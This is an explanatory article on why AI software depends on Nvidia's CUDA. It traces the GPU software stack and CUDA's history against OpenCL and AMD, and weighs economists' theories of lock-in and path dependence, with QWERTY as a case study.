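# How AI Software Became Locked In to Nvidia's CUDA, and What It Costs to Leave

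## What CUDA is and what economists mean by lock-in

CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary system for programming its graphics processors. It consists of a programming model, a compiler, a driver interface and a large collection of ready-made routines, and Nvidia supports it only on its own chips. The first public version came out in early 2007, and version 13.4.1 followed in September 2026. In the years between, researchers and companies wrote and tuned most AI software for CUDA first. Anyone who wants to run that software on a chip from AMD, Google or Amazon needs a substitute for every part of CUDA that the software uses. They then have to check that the results are still right, and usually spend even longer making the new version fast.

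Economists call this kind of situation lock-in, meaning that users stay with a supplier because leaving would cost them more than they would gain from a rival's product. Locked-in users sometimes could have had something better, but not always. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to tell these cases apart, largely using typewriter keyboards as the example.

### How a graphics processor runs a program

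A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. Ordinary processors (CPUs) use most of their transistors for control logic and cache, a fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits, to finish a single sequence of instructions as soon as possible, while GPUs use most of theirs for arithmetic. According to ai-hpc's study guide *CUDA and SIMT*, a CPU has 8 to 128 cores running at 3 to 5 gigahertz, and a GPU has thousands to tens of thousands of much simpler cores running at roughly half that speed. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, suits a GPU well because it can calculate each number in the result without waiting for the others.

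A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. It is usually short and does one operation. The programmer writes it for a single thread, and the GPU then runs a huge number of threads. AMD's *Programming model reference* defines these threads as instances of the same kernel, each with its own identifying number. Threads are grouped into blocks, and the blocks form a grid of one, two or three dimensions, according to Nvidia's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*. An example from Modular, the company behind a competing language called Mojo, starts 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, a little over a million threads in all. Each thread multiplies its block's number by 256 and adds its own position in the block to get the position of the one data element it has to process.

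Threads in the same block can share a small, fast memory and wait for one another at a barrier. Nvidia's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* describes these two features and the grouping of threads as CUDA's three core abstractions. A programmer who only wants correct answers needs to know little else about CUDA.

Making a kernel run fast takes more than making it run correctly. Nvidia's hardware runs threads in bundles of 32, called warps, and all 32 carry out the same instruction together. If a kernel sends even-numbered threads down one path and odd-numbered threads down another, the warp has to make two passes, one for each path, as Nvidia's *The CUDA Execution Model* illustrates. AMD's chips handle branches the same way. AMD's *Introduction to the HIP programming model* explains that the arithmetic units process the whole bundle, which it calls a "warp or wavefront", and throw away the results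 that don't apply. So a correct kernel can still waste half the chip's arithmetic capacity. Engineers therefore distinguish functional portability, where a program gives the right answers on another chip, from performance portability, where it also runs about as fast as that chip allows.

Little of this is unique to Nvidia. AMD's manuals describe the same arrangement of threads, and Modular's example uses identical index arithmetic in Mojo and in CUDA. A programmer who has learned to think in blocks and warps can use most of that knowledge elsewhere. The libraries and compilers underneath are harder to take along. Tracing a single line of code down to the chip shows where they are used.

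### One multiplication, layer by layer

Most researchers now write their models in PyTorch, a framework that Facebook's AI researchers published in early 2017. To multiply two matrices on a GPU, a PyTorch user creates `a` and `b` with the setting `device="cuda"`, which places them in the GPU's memory, and then writes `c = a @ b`. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the result contains about 16.8 million numbers. Each takes 4,096 multiplications, so the GPU performs about 69 billion multiplications for this one line of code.

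Python does almost none of the computation. The `@` sign calls PyTorch's compiled C++ code, where a component called the dispatcher looks up the operation (matrix multiplication) and the device (`cuda`) in a table to find the function that PyTorch's developers registered for that pair. The same lookup would find a different function for a matrix on another device, so none of the steps so far depend on Nvidia.

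The function for `cuda` passes the matrices' addresses, sizes and number format to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for linear algebra. cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and chooses one to fit the shape of the matrices, the number format and the generation of the chip. A beginner's kernel would give each number in the result its own thread and have every thread fetch its inputs from the GPU's main memory. But this multiplication uses each input number 4,096 times, so the arithmetic units would spend most of their time waiting for data. A good kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, copies a tile into the fast shared memory and uses it many times before fetching the next. The best tile size and the special matrix units that the kernel should use differ from one chip to another. Nvidia's engineers have been tuning kernels chip by chip for well over a decade.

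A kernel also has to be translated into instructions the chip can execute, in two stages. Nvidia's compiler first turns the source code into PTX, an intermediate code for an idealised Nvidia GPU that changes little between generations. A second step turns PTX into machine code for a specific generation. Nvidia normally completes both stages for cuBLAS before shipping the library. If a program comes with PTX but no machine code for the user's chip, the driver does the second stage on the user's computer, so an old program can run on a GPU that didn't exist when it was compiled.

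The driver, the software that controls the chip, puts the command to start the kernel into a queue that the GPU reads. Python continues without waiting, while the GPU assigns blocks of threads to its processors until the result is complete.

| Layer | What happens there | Only for Nvidia chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Python line | The user asks for `a @ b` | No |
| PyTorch's dispatcher | A lookup finds the function for this operation and device | No |
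| cuBLAS | The library picks a kernel for this shape, format and chip | Yes |
| Kernel | Threads multiply and add, tile by tile | Yes, as Nvidia tuned it; the method is general |
| PTX | Intermediate code carries the kernel across chip generations | Yes |
| Machine code | Instructions fit one generation of chip | Yes |
| Driver | The order to start reaches the GPU | Yes |

The word "cuda" in a user's program is one of the weaker ties to Nvidia, because PyTorch on AMD's GPUs accepts the same device name and existing scripts need no editing. Everything from cuBLAS down needs a replacement. Matrix multiplication is the easy case, since every chip maker supplies a library for it. But models also call cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, and those that run across many GPUs call NCCL, which moves data between them. Users who write only high-level operations such as `a @ b` can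 leave the replacements to other people, but some teams have written hundreds of their own CUDA kernels and have to replace those themselves.

### Switching costs, network effects and path dependence

That team faces what economists call switching costs. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the theory, traces these costs to a buyer's wish for his own successive purchases to work together. A laboratory that owns CUDA code wants its next chips to run it. If it changes supplier, whatever it has to spend to make the new chips run that code is a switching cost, on top of the price of the chips.

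Network effects come from compatibility with other users. They are direct when each new user makes the product more useful to the rest, as when two laboratories can run each other's code. They are indirect when they work through another group in the market, as when more CUDA users attract more developers to write CUDA libraries, and the libraries attract more users. A start-up that has never written CUDA code has no switching costs, but it still has a reason to choose CUDA because so many others write code for it. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "collective switching costs" for cases where early users' choices constrain those who come later.

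Lock-in "is seldom absolute", they add, and it affects large and small entrants differently. A large entrant that has to win over existing customers must cover their cost of switching. A small entrant that seeks only new customers may have an easier time than in an ordinary market, because an incumbent that charges everyone the same price will often prefer to keep it high for the customers it already has. Before anyone is locked in, firms compete hard for early users, partly through low prices, because later sales tend to follow.

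The third idea is path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, applied the term to sequences of economic change in which remote events, including chance ones, have an important influence on the eventual outcome. In David's example, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics nearly finished the layout now known as QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, few people depended on it yet. The United States had around 5,000 typewriters with that layout, and competitors were bringing out designs with no typebars to jam, some with more sensible keyboards.

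Touch typing appeared late in the 1880s, and from the beginning its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout that employers owned. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of other typewriters gave in and offered QWERTY as an option.

David identified three conditions that locked typists and manufacturers in to one keyboard layout. Typists' skills had to match their machines (technical interrelatedness). The whole system of machines, typists and schools became cheaper per user as it grew (economies of scale). And a typist who had learned one layout could not cheaply learn another (quasi-irreversibility of investment). All three have clear counterparts in chips, libraries and trained programmers. David notes that by the 1890s manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, while retraining typists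 was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Nvidia's competitors are in a similar position, because making a new chip suit the way CUDA programmers already work is often cheaper than retraining the programmers and rewriting their code.

### Arthur's model: how a small lead becomes a monopoly

The standard mathematical account of lock-in is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), which grew out of a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and an observer cannot predict the order in which they arrive. Each user chooses the technology that benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. Both technologies improve with use, so the benefit of each rises with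 the number of people who have already adopted it.

Consider a user who prefers B. Write n(A) and n(B) for the numbers of earlier adopters, a and b for the payoffs when there are none, and s for the gain that each earlier adopter adds. This user gets

a + s·n(A) from technology A, and

b + s·n(B) from technology B,

where b is larger than a. Technology A pays more once s·(n(A) − n(B)) is greater than b − a, that is, once A's lead exceeds (b − a)/s.

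Suppose people who prefer B get a = 8 from A and b = 10 from B, and each existing adopter of a technology adds s = 0.1 to its payoff. The threshold is then (b − a)/s = 2/0.1 = 20, so these people choose A once it is 21 adopters ahead. If people who prefer A get 10 from A and 8 from B, they likewise choose B once it leads by 21.

While neither side leads by more than 20 users, each new user chooses by personal taste, and the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one. It is certain to reach 21 for one side eventually, after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 users. From then on, every new user picks the leader, so the lead keeps growing.

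Chance early adoption can decide a market. If the race starts level, A and B each win half the time. If A starts with ten extra adopters, perhaps because one popular university course happened to use it, its chance of taking the whole market rises to 31/42, or about 74 per cent, although nobody's tastes have changed and A is no better than before.

Reversing the result soon becomes expensive. When A leads by 21 users, someone who prefers B gives up only 0.1 by choosing it, so a tiny subsidy would change his mind. After another thousand users choose A, he would give up 100.1. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies lose their effect on a market in this state, and that rational expectations about what other people will choose can make the lock-in worse.

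Arthur acknowledges that the model has limits. Two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the improvements from further use run out, or if their users' circumstances differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, for example, coexisted until the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of raw cotton. The more serious limit for CUDA is that nobody in the model owns A or B. The working paper explicitly excludes patented and proprietary methods, since an owner can set their price and restrict their use. Nvidia owns CUDA, and could fund libraries or give the software away to gain the lead that arises by chance in the model. The model therefore explains quite well why a lead in adoption tends to grow, but much less about how Nvidia gained one.

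### Was the keyboard a mistake?

Beyond path dependence, David argued that the typewriter industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak had patented in 1932. According to David, the Navy found that switching to Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy study is weak evidence, partly because Dvorak himself seems to have helped oversee it, as Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* mentions. A later test for the US government's General Services Administration was better designed. Its director, Earle Strong, retrained a group of typists on Dvorak's layout until they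 regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then trained that group further on Dvorak and an equally able group on QWERTY, and the Dvorak typists gained no advantage, according to *Dvorak keyboard layout*. Dvorak's supporters complain that Liebowitz and Margolis left out relevant facts about Strong, so the dispute was never fully settled. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

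On balance, the keyboard is poor evidence that markets settle on inferior products. It is still decent evidence for David's mechanism, which would have made an excellent keyboard just as hard to leave.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, who had already criticized the typewriter example, turned to the theory itself in their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They argued that economists had used "path dependence" for three different claims, and that the plausible ones had made the implausible one seem more credible.

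In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. An everyday example is the side on which a person parts his hair. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it and find it costly to undo, even though it was the best decision available to them. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and the only one of the three degrees that means the market failed. People knew, or could have known, that a better, feasible course was worth its full cost, but they did not take it.

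Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that the third degree occurs often, and they use another of Arthur's examples to explain why. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives 4, but B's payoff climbs faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. The first user chooses A, the next has even more reason to, and nobody adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that this is an avoidable error only if somebody knows the later payoffs, and anyone who knows them has a chance to make money. The owner of B could pay the first users to adopt it and recover the expense from the many who follow, much as a landowner might offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new district. Arthur's result depends on there being nobody who could profit this way.

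Their real-world case is the videocassette recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then, in the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours. VHS was ahead within months, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Beta by more than two to one. In terms of Arthur's formula, buyers cared so much about playing time that b − a was large, and Sony's lead was far smaller than the (b − a)/s needed to keep new buyers choosing Betamax.

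The argument about ownership is less convincing as a general rule, because a wealthy owner can also spend money to win early users for a mediocre product. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for early users is efficient in the simplest models, but they judge that the outcome is usually worse because buyers' expectations favour established firms and entry is hard.

Liebowitz and Margolis establish that a high switching cost is not, by itself, evidence of an error. A firm with an old machine is right to keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Similarly, a company with working CUDA code gains from a move only if its savings over the life of the new chips exceed the cost of rewriting and retesting the code. A huge cost estimate for moving a model to AMD's chips is therefore compatible with any of the three degrees of path dependence, and also with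 Nvidia's product having been the best one all along.

David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), partly by objecting to the definitions. He argues that path dependence describes a process, whereas the three degrees sort outcomes by their efficiency. His more serious objection is that the third degree requires a change that would leave people better off even after all the costs of negotiating and arranging it. Sensible people would already have made such a change, so the definition leaves the category almost empty, and the scarcity of examples proves little.

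His other point, which bears more directly on software, is that the three degrees take the cost of escape as given, although earlier decisions created some of that cost and other decisions might have avoided it. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David cites an estimate of $300 billion for repairing computer programs before the year 2000. Making those repairs was rational by the end of the 1990s, but much of the expense resulted from old choices about how to store a date. A CUDA user's estimate for rewriting code likewise measures what leaving costs now, but not how much of that sum a different choice of programming interface, years earlier, would have saved.

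David also uses "lock-in" more neutrally than his critics do. He means that a system has entered a state, good or bad, that it will not leave without a shock from outside. Microwave transmission was such a shock in the 1950s, when it undermined a regime of American telephone regulation that had looked permanent. A tool that made it very cheap to rewrite kernels for another chip would be a similar shock.

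Liebowitz and Margolis are right to ask for a feasible alternative before anyone calls an outcome a mistake, but David is also right that their test is so strict that failing it tells us little about the damage done along the way. David also disagrees with them about the burden of proof. He sees no reason to presume that a market has ended up near the best outcome until somebody shows otherwise. He suggests a more modest inquiry, in which the historian looks for a moment when several stable paths were open and asks whether the people who settled the matter gave much weight to the consequences that later turned out to be important. For CUDA, the obvious period to examine is the years just after 2007, when programmers still had several ways to write software for a GPU and few of them were thinking about neural networks.

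## 2006 to 2012: Nvidia puts CUDA on every card and OpenCL fails to displace it

By 2004 a graphics card could do some arithmetic several times faster than a CPU, but scientists who wanted that speed had to write their calculations as drawing operations. Buck and Purcell, in *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, compared a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4, which could in theory do about 6 billion floating-point multiplications a second, with an Nvidia gaming card that achieved over 20 billion in practice. The card's memory was also about four times as fast.

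### Calculations disguised as graphics

To simulate a cloud of moving particles with Buck and Purcell's method, a physicist stores the particles' positions as a texture, the kind of image that a game wraps around a solid object. She then writes a fragment program, which normally computes the colour of one pixel, to compute the new position of one particle. Finally, she has the card draw a rectangle with one pixel per particle, and each pixel in the result holds a particle's new position.

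This worked well as long as each particle moved independently. Fragment programs could not share memory that they wrote to, so any calculation that combined numbers needed a workaround. To find the largest value in a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, the programmer drew a picture a quarter of the size, in which each pixel kept the largest of four neighbours, and repeated this until one pixel was left, which took ten rounds of drawing. Sorting the same million numbers took 210 rounds. Copying the answer back to the CPU was also slow, and Buck and Purcell warned that the transfer could cancel the entire gain in speed.

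Ian Buck, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues built a language called Brook so that programmers could use the GPU without writing graphics code. Stanford University's *Brook Language* describes it as an extension of C whose main additions are streams, which are collections of data that the GPU can process in parallel, and kernels, which are functions applied to every element of a stream. Brook's compiler turned the streams into textures and the kernels into fragment programs. To add up a stream, the programmer wrote a short function around the line `result = result + a`, and Brook handled the rounds of drawing.

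In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) tested five applications, including ray tracing and the Fourier transform. They found that Brook ran them about as fast as hand-written GPU code and up to seven times faster than a CPU. But Brook could not remove the hardware's limits, and its kernels still had no shared memory for exchanging results.

Brook was also open source, and it ran on cards from both Nvidia and its rival ATI because it used the standard graphics interfaces. A portable language for GPU computing therefore existed more than two years before CUDA. Nvidia hired Buck in 2004 and paired him with John Nickolls, its director of architecture for GPU computing. They built CUDA, which ran only on Nvidia's chips.

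### A computing feature on a gamer's card

Nvidia announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, together with the GeForce 8800 graphics card. The new chip had 128 processor cores and the shared memory that Brook's kernels had lacked. Programs used the chip through a separate computing driver, without having to present their calculations as graphics. Nvidia claimed in its launch announcement that its C compiler "obsoletes streaming languages for GPU computing", which included Buck's own language, Brook.

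Nvidia initially aimed the cards, priced at $599 and $449, at hardcore gamers, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). Programmers at first had to register with Nvidia to get the CUDA tools, but Nvidia opened a public beta on 16 February 2007 (Nvidia, 2007). Version 1.0 followed in the middle of the year and, according to Nvidia's release notes, added support for two Quadro professional cards and several more GeForce models, the cheapest of which sold for about $100. With version 1.1, Nvidia built CUDA into the ordinary display driver, so gamers who updated their drivers could run CUDA programs even if they had never heard of CUDA.

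Nvidia put CUDA on gamers' cards too, rather than keeping it for its expensive professional cards. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the choice in a 2026 podcast interview, excerpts of which Glenn K. Lockwood published. Huang argued that developers want to reach many people, so the installed base is "the single most important part of an architecture". In terms of Arthur's model, Nvidia was using gamers' cards to build an early lead.

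Wccftech quotes Huang as saying that CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50 per cent when its gross margin was 35 per cent, and that the company's market value fell to about $1.5 billion. At that margin, a $100 card would have cost $65 to make before CUDA and $97.50 after it, leaving $2.50 for all other expenses. Lockwood's notes give a margin of 30 per cent, which would have meant a loss on every card.

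Nvidia's accounts from those years don't support this as a description of the whole company. In the year to January 2008, CUDA's first full year on sale, Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 46 per cent and a record profit of nearly $800 million. The margin dropped to about 34 per cent the following year, but that was during the financial crisis, and Nvidia also set aside almost $200 million for faulty laptop chips. At its lowest in late 2008, the company's market value was roughly $3 billion, twice the figure Huang recalls. On every chip, CUDA certainly took up space that games made little use of. How much this cost is hard to say, and Huang's figure is best treated as his recollection of a bad time.

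It is just as hard to tell from the share price what investors thought of CUDA. Stephen Witt, Huang's biographer, told Fortune (2025) that the price fell or stagnated for ten years while Huang developed the technology. That is about right measured from the October 2007 peak, which the shares did not pass again until 2016. But the shares had risen during CUDA's first year, and they were always erratic. DSHR's Blog (2024) counts eight falls of 45 per cent or more in 25 years. Investors at the time could see a games company spending money on a scientific market that barely existed. Witt's remark that Nvidia built the technology "without any customers" is an overstatement, since the launch announcement quoted some.

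### Winning the first users

One of those customers, Acceleware, sold software that simulates electromagnetic fields, which mobile phone makers used in their designs. Another, Headwave, analysed seismic surveys for oil companies. Both had good reasons to put up with an immature tool, since their heavy calculations split easily into independent pieces and they could make money from faster answers.

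Nvidia worked to make CUDA more mature. In slides for a French audience, Baratault (2008) dated the company's investment in GPU computing to 2004 and called it strategic. Nvidia had hired specialists in processor design, compilers and scientific computing, and it wanted businesses such as training companies, resellers and consultants to form around CUDA. The compiler and libraries were free to download. Programmers could also compile a CUDA program for an ordinary CPU and debug it there with familiar tools, as Nvidia (2007) advertised.

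Universities mattered at least as much. In the spring of 2007, when CUDA was still in beta, Nvidia's chief scientist David Kirk and the computer engineer Wen-mei Hwu taught a course on it at the University of Illinois. Their material became a widely used textbook in 2010. Nvidia made Illinois its first "CUDA Center of Excellence" in 2008, with funding attached, and later gave many other universities the same title. By Nvidia's count, the number of university courses teaching CUDA rose from 60 in 2008 to 640 in 2013. These courses helped entrench CUDA by training people to use it, as typing schools had done for QWERTY, though in CUDA's case the manufacturer helped set up the courses.

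Some of the most important early CUDA programs also came from Illinois, where researchers adapted NAMD and VMD, which they had written to simulate and display large molecules. John Stone, who worked on both, predicted in Nvidia's announcement of its Tesla computing cards that some programs would run a hundred times faster, on desktop machines instead of a cluster. In 2013 researchers at Illinois and two other universities used CUDA-accelerated tools to help work out the atomic structure of the shell around HIV's genetic material (Peddie, 2026, *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers*).

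The general claim that GPUs ran code a hundred times faster than CPUs deserves suspicion, because it often rested on comparing carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), by Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, tuned 14 kernels for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was about 2.5 times faster on average. Intel sold CPUs, so it had an interest in that result. Still, a gain of 2.5 times is worth having from a card that a laboratory can buy for a few hundred dollars.

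Nvidia courted large customers with discounts. In a December 2009 presentation, it offered a promotional price on the next generation of Tesla cards to anyone who bought the current ones by the end of January (Nvidia 2009). The presentation also quoted a manager at the oil-services company Schlumberger, who described his firm as "heavy users" of GPUs. Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts such bargains for early users. Many students needed no discount because their gaming computers already had a suitable card. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two consumer Nvidia GPUs.

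### AMD had the chips but kept changing the software

AMD bought ATI in 2006 and inherited its promising start in using graphics cards for general computing. That autumn, before Nvidia announced CUDA, volunteers for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on home computers, could already run its software on ATI's Radeon X1900 cards. The project reported speeds 20 to 40 times those of a CPU. AMD's computing cards, sold as Stream Processors and later as FireStream, continued to have competitive specifications. The FireStream 9250 of June 2008 could do a trillion calculations a second and cost less than $1,000.

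The software was much less steady. ATI's first interface, Close to Metal, had programmers work near the level of the chip's machine code, which was too difficult for most non-experts. In December 2007 AMD replaced it with a kit built around Brook+, its own version of the Stanford language. AMD's *User Guide* for the kit lists the original Brook paper among its references. Brook's inventor was working on CUDA at Nvidia while AMD was developing Brook+. AMD then turned to OpenCL, and in 2012 it dropped the FireStream line.

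A laboratory that followed AMD's advice from the beginning would have learned three programming systems in about five years. Over the same period Nvidia kept extending CUDA, and a kernel written in 2007 needed few changes to run on a chip from 2012. This difference probably hurt AMD more than any gap in hardware, because skills and code stay useful only if the system lasts.

### OpenCL: the same code, but not the same speed

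OpenCL was the most serious attempt to prevent lock-in to CUDA. Apple drafted it and in June 2008 handed it to the Khronos Group, an industry consortium that maintains open graphics standards. AMD, Intel, IBM and Nvidia took part, and the group published version 1.0 that December. An OpenCL kernel looks much like a CUDA kernel, but the code around it is longer because the programmer has to find a device, set up a queue and compile the kernel while the program is running. CUDA could do all of this automatically.

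OpenCL could perform about as well as CUDA. Fang, Varbanescu and Sips, in *A Comprehensive Performance Comparison of CUDA and OpenCL* (2011), ran 16 benchmarks in both systems and found that CUDA was at most 30 per cent faster for most of them. They concluded that the gap arose because programmers had often optimised the two versions differently and because Nvidia's CUDA compiler did some things better than its OpenCL compiler. Once they made the comparison fair, the two systems performed similarly. Moskewicz, Jannesari and Keutzer, in *A Metaprogramming and Autotuning Framework for Deploying Deep Learning Applications* (2016), came to the same conclusion for neural-network kernels on an Nvidia GPU.

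Code moved to another maker's chip could still give the right answer but run far below the chip's possible speed. AMD's chips of the time packed up to five operations from one thread into each instruction, and the compiler could fill all five places only if it found five independent operations. Nvidia's chips had no such requirement. If every step in a kernel needed the result of the step before, an Nvidia chip could hide the waiting by switching to other threads, but AMD's chip would leave four of the five places empty in every instruction and reach at most a fifth of its possible speed.

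Du, Weber and colleagues tested OpenCL matrix multiplication in *From CUDA to OpenCL* (2012). They tuned one kernel for an Nvidia Tesla C2050 and another for an ATI Radeon 5870, and each reached close to half of its chip's theoretical peak. Each kernel could also run on the other chip, but it performed worse there, so engineers still had to tune OpenCL code for each chip.

For someone with an Nvidia card, then, OpenCL ran about as fast as CUDA but required more code. Its advantage was that users could later switch to another vendor's hardware, but they would have to tune everything again. This helps explain why many researchers with deadlines chose CUDA.

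### Why the libraries mattered more than the language

Translating a kernel's text between the two systems is fairly easy. Moskewicz and colleagues wrote their kernels using the features that CUDA and OpenCL share and handled the remaining differences with simple text substitution, such as replacing CUDA's `threadIdx` with OpenCL's `get_local_id`. But this doesn't work for calls to cuBLAS. Nvidia ships that library already compiled, so the user has no kernel source to translate and needs a replacement library.

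Nvidia supplied cuBLAS and a library for Fourier transforms from CUDA's earliest releases, and its engineers kept retuning them, so users got faster programs without changing their own code. Moskewicz and colleagues estimated, on anecdotal evidence, that cuDNN, which Nvidia added in 2014, had taken perhaps more than 15 years of specialists' labour by 2016. They also tried to do without such a library on other chips. A programmer new to Qualcomm's mobile GPU needed a few weeks of part-time work to get reasonable performance from code tuned for Nvidia. On AMD's GPU, automatic tuning alone gave only modest results.

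OpenCL's sponsors never paid for an equivalent set of libraries. Through Khronos they funded a specification and conformance tests, and each chip maker wrote its own compiler and driver. AMD produced clBLAS, an OpenCL library for linear algebra, but nobody financed a full collection that ran fast on every member's hardware. Members had little incentive to do so, because a company that paid to tune kernels for all chips would have been helping its competitors sell theirs.

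Some of OpenCL's sponsors also had mixed motives. Nvidia supported OpenCL on its own cards, and one of its vice-presidents chaired the working group, but it did not support version 1.2, which Khronos published in 2011, until 2015. Apple wanted OpenCL for Macs and did not sell chips to supercomputing centres. In 2018 it told developers to stop using OpenCL, which it had created.

Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether users passed up a better alternative, and in these years users mostly had none. OpenCL offered a common language but lacked the tuned libraries it needed to match CUDA, and one research group could hardly have paid to develop them. A consortium could have, so the case for an avoidable mistake is stronger against OpenCL's sponsors than against the researchers who picked CUDA.

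### Counting the installed base

Nvidia's statistics reflect its decision to include consumer cards. In 2008 it counted 100 million CUDA-capable GPUs and 150,000 downloads of the CUDA tools, or one download for about every 670 cards. By 2013 the figures were 430 million and 1.6 million. Most of these cards belonged to people who never wrote any CUDA code, and the download figures may count a programmer who installed several versions more than once. The number of cards shows how many people a CUDA program could reach, which is what Huang cared about, but it is a poor measure of how many were using one.

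For CUDA's twentieth anniversary in November 2026, Nvidia counted more than 11 million developers and over 1,000 libraries, according to Peddie. These totals don't measure dependence. The developers "build on CUDA across the computing stack", in Peddie's paraphrase, which could include people who write only PyTorch and might not notice a change of chip. The library count doesn't show how many libraries have a good substitute elsewhere. Peddie adds that Nvidia's showcase examples, including AlexNet, don't measure CUDA's share of any field. A company has to examine its own programs to know how dependent it is, and Peddie advises technology chiefs to map which parts of their code call CUDA.

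## From 2012: deep-learning frameworks are written for CUDA first

Alex Krizhevsky was writing CUDA code for neural networks at the University of Toronto at least two years before AlexNet made that code famous. Most of it computed convolutions, which slide a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across an image and record how strongly each patch responds. His early routines ran on the GTX 280, an Nvidia gaming card. Krizhevsky reported on his home page that one small network ran roughly 140 times as fast as a plain C version on an Intel processor. He suspected that the gap would shrink if Intel added convolution to its maths library. Intel's engineers raised much the same objection in 2010 to claims of hundredfold speed-ups.

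In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) describes how Ilya Sutskever persuaded his fellow student Krizhevsky in 2011 to try ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs far larger than any before it. Krizhevsky already had a CUDA program, cuda-convnet, that trained networks on small images. He extended it to several GPUs and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, AlexNet, on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label for about 15 per cent of the pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Leading papers in computer vision soon went from almost never using neural networks to almost always using them.

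Before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland had won four image-recognition contests in 2011 with a similar network, DanNet. They also trained it on Nvidia cards, but their datasets were smaller and the results did little to change other researchers' views. Both teams programmed in CUDA, so the breakthrough would probably have come on Nvidia's hardware whichever team had made it.

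Krizhevsky published his code, and his later work on it shows how much upkeep such code needs, even for one manufacturer's chips. He wrote a new convolution for Nvidia's GTX 580 that was several times faster than the old one, and then *cuda convnet2*, which improved training times on Nvidia's next generation, Kepler.

### Who wrote the back ends

Most researchers didn't want to write CUDA themselves, so they used frameworks. A framework needs separate code, called a back end, to produce or call the right kernels for each kind of chip. In the table, "official" means the framework's own maintainers released the support.

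| Framework | First release | Who wrote the CUDA back end | Official support for other accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | Late 2000s | A laboratory at the University of Montreal | None completed; an OpenCL version stayed unfinished |
| Torch7 | 2011 | Its academic authors, later with Facebook engineers | None; a volunteer made an OpenCL version |
| Caffe | 2013 | Yangqing Jia and colleagues at Berkeley | None in the main version; OpenCL had a separate branch |
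| TensorFlow | November 2015 | Google | Google's own TPU chip, open to outside users from 2018; AMD has published its own build since August 2018 |
| PyTorch | January 2017 | Facebook, starting from Torch's code | AMD from March 2021, at first as a beta; TPUs through a separate package |

The academics who wrote the first three frameworks had Nvidia cards and wrote for those, which left AMD out without anyone needing to exclude it. The maintainers of an OpenCL version of Caffe had to reproduce every change to the original, and they were always behind.

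PyTorch's lack of official AMD packages did the most damage, because researchers adopted PyTorch as their standard framework during the four years before those packages arrived. AMD maintained its own version in the meantime, so users could run PyTorch on an AMD card in 2019, but they had to install a different version from the one in the tutorials.

### What cuDNN took over

Torch7, Theano and Caffe each had their own kernels for the same few operations, and each team had to retune them whenever Nvidia changed its chips. In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) proposed that Nvidia do this work once for everybody. Their library covered convolution, pooling (which shrinks an image by keeping the largest or average value in each patch), the common activation functions, softmax (which turns scores into proportions) and some routines for rearranging data. It handled the forward calculation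 and the backward one that training needs. With cuDNN and cuBLAS, a programmer could train a standard image network without writing any parallel code.

Convolution was the hard part to optimize. A direct implementation has seven nested loops, and eleven numbers specify the convolution's shape, including the number of images, the size of the filter and how far the filter moves at each step. A kernel that is fast for one shape can be slow for another. Krizhevsky's second program, for example, performed well on large batches of images but poorly on batches of 64 or fewer.

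cuDNN's designers turned convolution into matrix multiplication, which Nvidia had already tuned heavily. One matrix holds the filters, one to a row. The other has a column for every position in the output, listing all the input numbers that the filter covers there. Neighbouring positions overlap, so the same input number appears again and again, up to 81 times with a filter of nine by nine. Storing that matrix could fill the GPU's memory. cuDNN therefore builds it one tile at a time in the fast on-chip memory, multiplies the tile and discards it.

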